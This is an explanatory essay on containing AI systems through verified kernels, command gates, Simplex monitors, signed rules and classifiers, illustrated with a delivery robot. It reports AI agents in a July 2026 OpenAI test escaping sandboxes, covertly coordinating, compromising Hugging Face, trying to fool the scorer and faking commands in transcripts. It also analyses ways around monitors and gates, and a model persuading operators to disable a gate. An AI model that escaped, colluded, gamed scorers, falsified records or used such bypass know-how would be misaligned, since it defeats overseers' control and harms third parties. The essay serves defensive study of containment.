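CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale University, shows that a multicore kernel can be verified. According to *seL4 in Australia*, the CertiKOS developers used a simpler and more restricted design, giving up some speed to make verification easier. Their main method doesn't extend directly to seL4, which is more complex.

This comparison comes from seL4's developers, who have reason to prefer their own approach. Heiser also argues that all other verified kernels use access-control lists, which leaves programs on them vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. That vulnerability would matter less on the delivery robot than on a general-purpose computer, because the robot's programs and their connections stay the same while it runs. A more restricted kernel might therefore be enough for the robot if the kernel's proof covered the protections the builder needed.

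### An attack on a helicopter in flight

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Its flight computer reads the sensors and controls the aircraft, while its mission computer communicates with the ground and processes camera images. The mission computer originally ran a single large application on Linux. In 2013, professional testers working for DARPA broke into this version and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

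Boeing's engineers then redesigned the mission computer in stages:

1. They put the existing Linux system in a virtual machine on seL4. This didn't make it safer, but it allowed them to divide it up.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines, with only the connections it needed, and moved access to the network into a separate program.
3. They replaced the most important parts with small programs that ran directly on seL4. These handled communication with the ground, cryptography and the mission manager, which managed the helicopter's tasks.

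They left the camera software in a Linux virtual machine, which they expected to have security flaws. They wrote the new programs for communication, cryptography and mission management in Ivory, a language that prevents many memory errors. The network program was in ordinary C, but the messages it carried were encrypted. An attacker who took it over could alter or insert packets but couldn't produce an authorised command for the flight computer.

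The testers attacked the new version with far more help than most attackers would have. They had all the code and documentation and access to all external communication. They also started with superuser rights in the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already broken into it. Hostile code that took over the robot's model and the Linux system around it would be in a similar position.

In February 2017, testers attacked the helicopter during a flight with a safety pilot on board. One attack came from rogue camera software, and another from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course without the pilot touching the controls. The testers couldn't escape from the camera's virtual machine into the other programs. Klein and colleagues say the worst they could do from there was to send false data to the mission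 manager, which checked what it received.

The contrast with 2013 is good evidence that the redesign worked. It doesn't show how much the proof contributed, because the engineers had also split up the software and rewritten important parts in a safer language. An unverified microkernel running the same redesigned software might have survived these attacks too. Measuring the proof's contribution would require attacking two versions that differed only in the kernel, and even then the testers might miss a flaw in the unverified one.

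Anderson warned that another team might find what the first one missed, and a time limit makes that more likely. Suppose the designers think there is a 20% chance that a serious flaw remains, and the testers would find such a flaw half the time. If the testers find nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. The integrity proof covers every program an attacker could write, including ones that would take years to discover. But it depends on assumptions about hardware, start-up and configuration, which a test on the finished aircraft can check in practice.

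The test also covered parts that had no proof. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between their proofs and the security of the whole system was still informal, and they used the attacks partly to look for assumptions they had missed. DARPA later invited people at the 2021 DEF CON security conference to try to take over a drone running seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded, which adds some evidence from outside the project, though again only about the attacks people tried.

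The remaining route is false data from the camera, which matters much more for the delivery robot than for the helicopter. The helicopter could fly safely even when the testers controlled its camera software, because other programs decided how to fly. The robot's model chooses the wheels' speed and direction, so its gate has to catch unsafe requests that look plausible.

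## Checking each command before a device acts on it

A request for 1.4 metres per second is harmless on an empty pavement and dangerous half a metre from a wheelchair. The gate therefore can't judge a request by its numbers alone. It also has to know what is around the robot and how quickly the robot can stop. For each request, the gate does the following:

1. It copies the request into its own memory, so that the model can't change it later.
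2. It reads the robot's speed and surroundings from sensors that the model can't influence.
3. It applies its rules to the request and the readings together.
4. It passes the request on, changes it, or replaces it with a command of its own.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes the same arrangement for aircraft, cars and spacecraft. It calls the request the desired input and the gate's output the actual input. The gate has to keep the machine safe and, within that limit, should keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. The check doesn't depend on how the desired input was produced, so engineers don't have to repeat the safety analysis when somebody installs a larger model.

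### A braking rule

Suppose the operator buys a faster version of the robot for cycle paths, with a top speed of 4 metres per second. A fixed speed limit can't prevent collisions at that pace, so the gate applies this condition to each requested speed v:

`v²/(2a) + vt ≤ d`

Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead, a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve, and t is the delay before they take effect. The robot covers vt metres during the delay and v²/(2a) metres while braking, so the left side is the total distance it needs to stop. The table shows what happens when a = 2 m/s², t = 0.1 s and d = 1.5 m.

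| Model's request | Distance needed to stop | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.2 m | Passes it on |
| 3 m/s | 2.55 m | Changes it to 2.25 m/s, which needs 1.49 m |
| 3 m/s, while the distance sensor isn't responding | Unknown, because d is missing | Replaces it with full braking |

The gate finds the speed limit by solving v² + 0.4v − 6 = 0, which gives 2.258 m/s, and rounding down. If the robot were travelling at 3 m/s, it would hit the obstacle at about 2 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

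A tenth of a second later, the robot has covered 22.5 cm at 2.25 m/s, and the limit has fallen to about 2.07 m/s. Slowing to that speed in the next tenth of a second takes a deceleration of 1.8 m/s², which the brakes can manage. The gate therefore never allows a speed that would make the next limit impossible to obey. Hobbs and colleagues call this property viability. A rule that only forbade touching an obstacle wouldn't have it. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit it yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

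### Wrong facts and missing rules

The rule depends on an accurate value of d. Suppose the builder leaves out a distance sensor to save money and has the model estimate d from its camera frames. The model reports 5 metres, by mistake or on purpose, and the gate approves 3 m/s because 2.55 is less than 5. The robot hits the obstacle even though the gate's code has no bug and the kernel has enforced every entry in the access table. To avoid this, the gate needs its own distance sensor, and the model process must not be able to write to that sensor or its driver. The sensor and driver then become part of the trusted computing base.

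The assumed braking deceleration, a, can be wrong too. If wet leaves halve it, a robot travelling at 2.25 m/s needs 2.76 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.6 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the mathematical model. The builder could use a = 1 m/s² in the rule, but that lowers the speed limit to 1.63 m/s on dry days as well.

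The rule doesn't cover every hazard. At the top of a flight of steps, a sensor that points straight ahead finds nothing in the way, so d is large and the gate allows full speed. The rule also assumes that obstacles stay still. A robot stopping from 2.25 m/s takes about 1.2 seconds and ends up a centimetre from where the obstacle was, so it would hit a child running towards it. The builder can add a downward-facing sensor and a margin for moving people, but only after somebody has thought of these hazards. Because the gate checks each request separately, it may also miss harm that comes from a sequence of allowed requests.

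### Switching to a simpler controller

The robot can escape most dangers by braking, but an aircraft can't stop in the air and needs a series of correct commands to get out of a dive. In the Simplex architecture, a second controller supplies these commands. Crenshaw (2008) attributes the architecture to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha and describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

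A Simplex system has a capable controller that nobody has verified, such as an AI model, and a backup controller simple enough to analyse. A monitor decides which of them controls the machine. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, so when it must switch depends on the backup's abilities.

F-16 fighter jets carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, with a human pilot in the model's place. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a tight turn. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The system predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

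The system's designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off, so the designers measured when pilots flying towards the ground felt they had to pull up, and made the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained. The system also stays inactive when a subsystem it relies on fails. That is reasonable when a trained pilot can take over, but the robot's gate should brake instead, because the only other controller is the untrusted model.

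Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, combine Simplex with hypervisor isolation. They run a neural network on Linux in one virtual machine, and put the sensors, actuators, monitor and backup controller in another. If an attacker takes over Linux, or the network responds too late, the monitor can still switch to the backup. The researchers tested the design on a rover and on a pendulum that falls over unless constantly balanced, and report that the backup prevented faults caused by the network. For the pendulum, they calculated in advance a set of states from which the backup could always recover. The rover was too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and distance from obstacles.

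*SOTER* (2018) describes a simulation in which a drone flew between random points for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The unverified controllers flew it more than 96% of the time. A backup took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched to the backup, but the computer didn't run it in time. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 rescues, as the wording suggests, Simplex failed in about 24% of emergencies. *SOTER* suggests that a real-time operating system would avoid such crashes, though the simulation didn't test this. A processor-time budget for the backup serves the same purpose.

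The backup doesn't always need its own proof. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that proof, which lets engineers use a neural network as the backup too. In the general approach that Hobbs and colleagues explain, the system keeps calculating where the backup would take the machine from its current state, and it can always return to the last path it found to be safe.

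The builder must also decide when the model regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, a bad model may cause the same danger again, and the machine jerks as control switches back and forth between the model and the backup. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as a human operator's approval. Latching protects better against a hostile model, but one false alarm can then leave the robot stopped on the pavement until an operator responds.

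### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

Some policies are beyond any monitor of this type, however well somebody writes its rules. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that see only the steps a program takes and can only halt it. He proved that they can enforce nothing but safety properties, which are rules that forbid some identifiable bad event. Call one complete run of a program an execution. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must meet three conditions:

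- Each execution passes or fails by itself, without comparison to other executions.
- Once the beginning of an execution has broken the policy, nothing later can repair it.
- Every execution that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

These conditions follow from the fact that the monitor observes only one execution, has no information about later events, and must act at a definite moment.

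The rule that the robot's wheels must not start to turn while its parcel lid is open meets all three. Schneider represents such a rule as an automaton, which has a set of states and a list of the steps allowed in each. For this rule, two states are enough:

| State | Lid opens | Lid closes | Wheels start to turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Change to "open" | No change | Allow |
| Open | No change | Change to "closed" | Halt the program |

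The rule that the robot must eventually deliver its parcel isn't a safety property, because the robot could always deliver it later.

Noninterference fails the first condition because it compares what an observer would see in different executions. Suppose the secret is one bit in a camera frame, and the model then sends one bit over the radio. A harmless model that chooses its bit at random can produce four executions, while a leaking model that copies the secret can produce only two of those four.

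| Secret bit | Bit sent | Harmless model | Leaking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Possible | Possible |
| 0 | 1 | Possible | Never |
| 1 | 0 | Possible | Never |
| 1 | 1 | Possible | Possible |

Each of the leaking model's executions could also have come from the harmless model. A monitor that observes a secret of 1 followed by a transmitted 1 can't distinguish the two models, so if it allows everything the harmless model does, it also allows the leak. It can prevent the leak only with a stricter rule. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it reads a file. On the robot, a similar rule would also block legitimate status codes.

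Deadlines cause a different problem. Suppose the policy requires the operator's stop command to reach the motor within 0.1 seconds. This is a safety property, because a monitor can detect when time runs out. But halting a program doesn't stop the clock, so the monitor can only detect the missed deadline, not prevent it. Monitors therefore can't enforce every safety property, and Schneider's theorem gives only an upper limit on what they can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refines the result by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The robot's gate can prevent the wheels from turning, but it can only observe a pedestrian stepping out.

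A command gate can also replace a bad command instead of halting the model. According to Schneider, letting the program continue with a different step doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies. Replacing the command still matters a lot for a moving robot, because halting the software doesn't stop the wheels.

Replacing commands also makes rules harder to combine. If two monitors can only halt a program, running both enforces both policies. But if one rule requires a robot to brake for an obstacle and another requires it to clear a tram line, somebody has to decide which takes priority. Hobbs and colleagues say researchers are still working out how best to design systems with several recovery actions.

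### Governable AI and its signed rules

The boldest claim for a command gate comes from Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*. They say that their design can control an AI that has unlimited intelligence, knows the source code of every component and is trying to cause a catastrophe. They make three main assumptions:

- The AI and the machine it controls run on physically separate devices.
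- The AI can attack through software and networks, but not by tampering with hardware.
- People can write rules that prevent the foreseeable dangers.

In one example, the AI in a self-driving car sends commands to a controller, a separate computer wired to the sensors, steering and brakes. A rule module on the controller checks each command and outputs either a command that obeys the rules or nothing. For instance, if the steering angle exceeds the maximum for the current speed, the module reduces it to that maximum. The module translates its rules from near-natural language and stores them as data, so a traffic authority could update them without changing code.

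A digital signature protects the rules from the AI:

1. An official plugs a USB key into a computer that is never online. A chip in the USB key holds a private signing key, which never leaves the chip.
2. The computer calculates a hash of the rule file, a number that changes if anything in the file changes.
3. The chip signs the hash with the private key.
4. Somebody copies the rules and the signature to the controller.
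5. The rule module calculates the hash again and checks the signature with a matching public key. It loads the rules only if they match.

The copying in step 4 needs no protection, because the check would reveal any change. The module also checks the version number, which should stop an attacker from restoring an old signed file with a higher speed limit. The design can require several officials to sign. The module's code is also signed, and a security chip and the operating system check that signature before the code starts.

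The kernel lets only the rule module use the actuators. Wang and colleagues publish a short program that runs inside the Linux kernel whenever a process opens a file. If the file is named `secure_ctrl`, which represents the actuator port, and the process ID isn't the rule module's, the kernel refuses to open it.

A process with superuser rights could get around the published rule by renaming the device file or creating another one for the same device, because the program wouldn't recognise the new name. Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim that their rule covers such processes. The rule also relies on a process ID that Linux can give to another process after the module exits. A builder could close both gaps with a mandatory policy such as SELinux's.

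### What the experiments and the proof cover

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to plan routes on square grids of road and non-road cells. They generated 10 maps of each size and ran the model 10 times on each map.

| Size of map | Model alone | Model with the rule module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

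The percentages show how often the model reached its destination. When the model tried to leave the road, the module returned an explanation of the error and prompted it again until it chose a permitted step. The improvement therefore comes partly from the explanations and repeated attempts. The module can stop a model from leaving the road, but it can't make a hostile model reach the destination, because that model could drive back and forth forever. With only 100 runs for each size, 100 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, even if the runs were independent.

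In other tests, Linux prevented an altered version of the module from starting and an altered rule file from being read. It also stopped a process called "malicious_ai" from opening the actuator port. These results show that the mechanisms work against obvious attacks, but they are little evidence of how well the mechanisms would hold up against an attacker who looks for a way around them.

The proof concerns a command c, a set of rules r and the state s of the car. The function rectify(c, r, s) gives the command that the rules should produce. In simplified form, with q as the officials' rules, the proof runs:

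```
Rules:       for every c and s, rectify(c, q, s) is acceptable in s
Module:      for every c, r and s, module(c, r, s) = rectify(c, r, s)
Signatures:  the loaded code is the module, and the loaded rules are q
Conclusion:  for every c and s, the loaded code's output is acceptable in s
```

Only the third line needs much proof. Wang and colleagues derive it from the properties of signatures and hashes, and it rules out a substituted module or edited rules. The first two lines assume that the rules are good enough and that the module has no bugs. If both assumptions are true and the right code is running, it follows almost immediately that the car gets only acceptable commands.

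### Would it withstand unlimited intelligence?

A valid signature shows that the module's code is what its developers signed, but not that the code is free of flaws. If the module has a bug that lets an overlong command overwrite part of its memory, the AI could send such a command and take over the running module. The file on the disk wouldn't change, so its signature would remain valid. Restarting the controller would load the original code, which has the same bug, and the AI could send the same command again.

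The operating system has this problem on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues treat attacks on it as blocked because a security chip checks it at start-up. Their prototype uses Linux, which Biggs and colleagues estimated had about 13,000 bugs. Under the threat model, the AI knows every vulnerability, so it would know which of these bugs it could reach through the connection to the controller. The physical separation helps because the AI can't run its own code or make system calls on the controller, but it can still send data to the controller's network software and to the module.

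Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the module simple enough to verify completely and name tools that could do this, but their experiments don't include such a verification. They also propose building the module from existing rule engines such as Drools, whose years of use they cite as a sign of reliability. That record is reasonable evidence against accidental faults, but much weaker evidence that an attacker searching for new faults would find none. A small module on a verified kernel would bring the design closer to what they claim for it.

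Wang and colleagues also overstate the strength of cryptography. They say that even an infinitely intelligent AI could break a signature only by trying every key, which would take far longer than the Earth will exist. But the signature methods they list rely on mathematical problems, such as factoring large numbers, that nobody has proved are hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve these particular problems quickly, and an AI with unlimited intelligence would presumably find any shortcut that exists. The signatures still protect well against known methods of attack, and the builder probably has more reason to worry about other parts of the system.

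The remaining assumptions exclude much of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues say the completeness of the rules is not a technical issue and leave it out of scope. Yet one of their sample rules is to slow down or brake for obstacles, and turning that into numbers for distance, braking and delay takes technical knowledge. The proof also treats the state s as known, so it doesn't cover a sensor that reports 5 metres when the true distance is 1.5. The hardware assumption excludes their own example of an AI that uses a robot to solder its own output to the actuators.

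*Governable AI* gives good reasons to expect that an AI can't edit the rules or replace the module, as long as it can't exploit a bug in the software that checks them. The paper therefore doesn't establish control over an AI of unlimited intelligence. Keeping the rules as signed data is useful even for much weaker models, because a faulty update or a careless technician can't change the speed limit without the officials' signatures.

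### A learned classifier in the kernel

Fixed rules suit speeds and angles, but many AI agents issue requests in text, such as commands to delete files or send messages, and nobody can list every harmful text. In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) tried using a language model to judge these requests. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard through which agents call software tools. In Son's experimental operating system, Anima OS, the kernel applies several fixed checks to each tool call, such as whether the agent may use the tool and how often it has done so. The kernel also has the agent's own language model, which has about 7 billion parameters, classify the call. It saves the state of the agent's conversation before querying the model and restores it afterwards, so that the query can't affect what the agent writes next. The kernel compares how strongly the model favours the answers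 "Safe" and "Dangerous", and blocks the call if the model's confidence in "Dangerous" is above 90%.

Son puts the check in the kernel because an agent can skip or overwrite a safety library that runs inside its own process.

Son tested the system on 101 tool calls, 37 of them dangerous.

| | All checks | Without the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls blocked | 30 of 37 | 10 of 37 |
| Dangerous calls missed | 7 of 37 (19%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |
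| Harmless calls blocked | 9 of 64 (14%) | 9 of 64 (14%) |
| F1 score | 0.789 | 0.357 |

The F1 score combines the share of dangerous calls that the system catches with the share of blocked calls that are dangerous, and a perfect system scores 1. Son doesn't give the number of harmless calls blocked without the classifier, but the F1 score implies that it was nine. The false alarms therefore probably came from the fixed rules. The classifier caught 20 more dangerous calls, which is a real advantage for requests in text.

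A miss rate of 19% is still far too high for a boundary that has to withstand a hostile model. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 88%. A model that can choose its wording might do better. In one of Son's examples, the classifier approved a command that renamed every file in a website's directory, hiding them. The command looks like ordinary tidying unless the reader knows what the directory is for.

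The figures are also uncertain because Son wrote and labelled the test calls. External tests show that the classifier recognises harmful text in general, but they don't include tool calls. Son discloses that six system calls that reach resources, including ones for fetching data and sending messages, don't yet pass through the gate. The design therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that every access go through the mediator.

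The classifier would also be too slow to check commands to the robot's wheels. A check takes about 358 milliseconds, so the gate could handle fewer than three requests a second instead of ten. If the robot waited for each answer, the delay in the braking rule would grow from 0.1 to about 0.46 seconds, and the speed limit at 1.5 metres would fall from 2.25 to 1.69 m/s. The fixed checks and the log entry together take 11.3 microseconds. Son measured the 358 milliseconds outside Anima OS. Inside it, a different set of requests averaged 2.6 seconds each.

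Like Guillotine's detector, the classifier adds a black box to the trusted computing base. People can read the braking rule and work out every speed it permits, but nobody can do that with the classifier's 7 billion parameters. Anima OS doesn't check a signature on the classifier at startup, so someone who replaced the file could change every verdict. Wang and colleagues' signatures would prevent that replacement but not the classifier's own mistakes.

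A builder who uses both fixed rules and a classifier should let the classifier refuse requests that the rules allow, but never approve requests that the rules refuse. That way, the classifier's misses can't weaken the rules, though its false alarms can still block useful work. A classifier would have little to check on the delivery robot, because the gate accepts only a speed, a steering angle and one of eight status codes.

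## Harm through permitted channels

Even one of the robot's eight status codes can do harm. Suppose the operator's billing program charges the customer £4 whenever it receives "delivered". If the model process sends that code while the parcel is still under the lid, the customer pays for a delivery that hasn't happened, even though the kernel has enforced every entry in the access table and the gate has sent a code from its list. Isolation controls where the model's output goes, but the harm depends on whether the message is true and what the billing program does with it.

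### What an update server can reach

Suppose the builder lets the model process download street maps and software packages from the operator's update server, and upload fault reports to it. This adds one entry to the access table, but the server has connections of its own:

```
model process → update server
update server → public websites
update server → other robots
update server → this robot's command gate
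update server → staff at the operator's office
```

The builder finds what the model can reach by following the arrows from the model process, as in the capability graph, until they lead to nothing new. The robot's kernel enforces only the first arrow. What can pass along the others depends on the server's software and on whether the model can take control of it.

| Where the server leads | What the model can do with ordinary requests | What it can do if it takes over the server |
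|---|---|---|
| Public websites | Make the server look for a package, whose name can carry data out | Exchange any data with any site |
| Other robots | Leave a file that their models read | Send them altered software |
| The command gate | Nothing | Replace the gate's software, unless the gate checks a signature made elsewhere |
| The operator's staff | Send them a fault report | Send messages that seem to come from the server |

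Nothing in the middle column requires a bug. If a package name can have 52 characters, each chosen from a set of 32, a single request for a package that doesn't exist can carry 260 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install packages from an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around this isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

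Some of the agents' activity was ordinary use of the package service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given the agents shared credentials for installing packages. From May, agents used these to leave notes for each other, without exploiting any flaw. In July, they found another way to do this. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the second method required only the permissions needed to install packages, because the service didn't keep its users apart. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

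The agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service. One agent had gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network rules still blocked its attempt to reach the internet. It got out by attacking the package service, which it was allowed to contact. With internet access, agents found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of its data-processing workers and copy four private code repositories.

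OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet through it again the next day. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20.

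Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve by the intended method, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

METR's independent account has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and let OpenAI remove confidential details. METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR didn't check OpenAI's own report, so the account of the earlier warnings comes only from OpenAI.

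The incident was partly an ordinary failure of isolation, because the agents had to exploit software flaws to reach the internet. But a reach graph would have shown the package service as a route out before anyone knew of those flaws.

### Trusted software that acts on the model's files

A kernel treats a file as a series of bytes, which the program that opens the file may interpret as instructions. Suppose a coding agent that may write only to a project's directory adds a harmful step to the project's build script. If the programmer later builds the project outside the sandbox, the script runs with all the programmer's rights, even though the agent never left the sandbox.

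In a similar incident, an agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face. When the company's software processed the dataset, it disclosed confidential information, including credentials for internal systems. The software was a confused deputy because it used its own access rights while processing an outsider's file. At OpenAI, agents replaced the package service's stored copy of some trusted software with their own version. Another machine that requested the software could have received and run the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

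Programs that check a model's work also read what it wrote. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to examine their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look in places as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded the commands the agents sent while the machine ran something else. A monitor should therefore also record effects, such as network connections, from outside the sandbox.

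A builder can reduce this risk by opening the model's files only in programs that have no more rights than the model. But the output is usually useless unless a person or program with greater rights acts on it. For example, the billing program has to charge customers. The gate could use its own sensors to confirm that the lid had opened near the right address before it sends "delivered". This would prevent a charge for a parcel that never left the robot, but it wouldn't show that the right person took it.

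### Why a kernel can't judge a payment

Suppose the operator also lets the model pay for repairs. The model requests a £40 payment to a local workshop for a new wheel. The payment is harmful only if the workshop didn't fit the wheel, but the request is the same either way.

Let m be the request, s everything recorded on the machine, and w the facts that aren't recorded there. Whether the payment does harm depends on all three, but a check can use only the first two:

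```
wheel fitted:      harm(m, s, w₁) = no
wheel not fitted:  harm(m, s, w₂) = yes
the check:         check(m, s) is the same in both cases
```

The check must either allow both payments or refuse both. A faster computer or a cleverer rule wouldn't help, because the missing fact isn't on the machine. A signed receipt from the workshop would help, since it adds evidence about w to s, but the operator would then have to trust the workshop. A kernel usually has even less information than this check, because it receives only a request to send some bytes over a connection. The same problem applies to instructions. "Switch off the distance sensor" is good advice before cleaning the sensor but bad advice while the robot is moving.

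Harm can also come from actions that are each acceptable alone. If the gate allows payments of up to £50, the model can make 40 payments of £45 in a day and spend £1,800. The gate can prevent this by limiting the daily total. Such harm is harder to prevent when the actions happen on different machines. Suppose five robots, each 60 cm wide, stop side by side across a pavement 3 metres wide. Each gate allows its robot to stop because stopping is normally safe, but together the robots block the way for someone in a wheelchair. A central program could forbid this only if somebody had anticipated it.

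The agents in the OpenAI incident divided up their work too. METR describes agents that risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Someone who read only one agent's transcript could easily have missed the larger project.

### When people do what the model suggests

The robot's operator can do things that no access table covers, such as unplugging the gate. If the model can write fault reports in ordinary language, it can claim that the gate's distance sensor is broken and ask a technician to send commands through the diagnostic port instead, and the kernel can't stop the technician from agreeing.

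*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI models and people change opinions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

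| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

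In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A gate can enforce this limit by counting words and delaying replies, without understanding the text. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and at that speed a 1,000-word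 fault report would take about half an hour to arrive.

These results don't show how often an operator would obey a model. The participants were survey volunteers giving opinions or small donations, whereas an operator has procedures to follow and may be able to check the facts. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. But a single approval can send a payment or disable a gate before the effect fades. An operator may also deal with the same model every day, and the study didn't test whether repeated conversations strengthen the effect.

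### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers argue that containment is impossible in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from the halting problem, the result that Harrison and colleagues also relied on: no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their argument runs as follows:

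1. Suppose an algorithm called Harm could always decide whether a given program with a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
4. Harm could therefore decide whether any program stops. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

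They then assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They define containment as blocking any of its actions that would harm people and allowing all others. A controller that always did this correctly would need Harm, so such a controller can't exist either.

The proof does show that there is no general test for harmful programs. But their definition of containment requires the controller never to block a harmless action, which is more than safety needs:

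```
Exact containment:         allow an action if and only if it is harmless
Conservative containment:  allow an action only if it is harmless
```

The proof rules out only exact containment. A controller that refuses every action is conservative and trivial to build, and one that refuses a whole class of actions can be both conservative and useful. Suppose HaltHarm runs in the robot's model process, and its harmful step is a direct write to the motor controller. If T runs forever, the program never attempts the write. If T stops, the program attempts the write and the processor blocks it. The kernel doesn't have to predict whether T will stop. seL4's integrity theorem covers every program because it doesn't depend on such predictions either.

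A conservative rule refuses harmless actions of the same class as harmful ones, and it prevents only harms that need a refused action. It doesn't prevent a false report that a parcel was "delivered". A computer could examine all eight codes in an instant, but that wouldn't show whether the customer has the parcel, so the difficulty in this case isn't the halting problem.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, raises the same objection as Harrison and colleagues, that people can still prove things about particular programs. It adds that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That seems unlikely for coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs, but isolation doesn't require this restriction because only the kernel and the gate need analysis. Even *On Controllability of AI*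 (2020), which doubts that anyone can contain a powerful AI, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence restricted in this way couldn't help with problems such as epidemics or poverty. An AI that manages an epidemic would need to give advice, order supplies and contact many people, so a rule that refused all of these actions would make it useless. This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't show that the rule would fail to prevent the harms those actions could cause.

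They also accept that approximate tests are possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero. Even a small error rate matters when there are many requests. If a robot sends 360,000 motion requests in a ten-hour day, a test that wrongly approves one request in a million would make a mistake about every three days.

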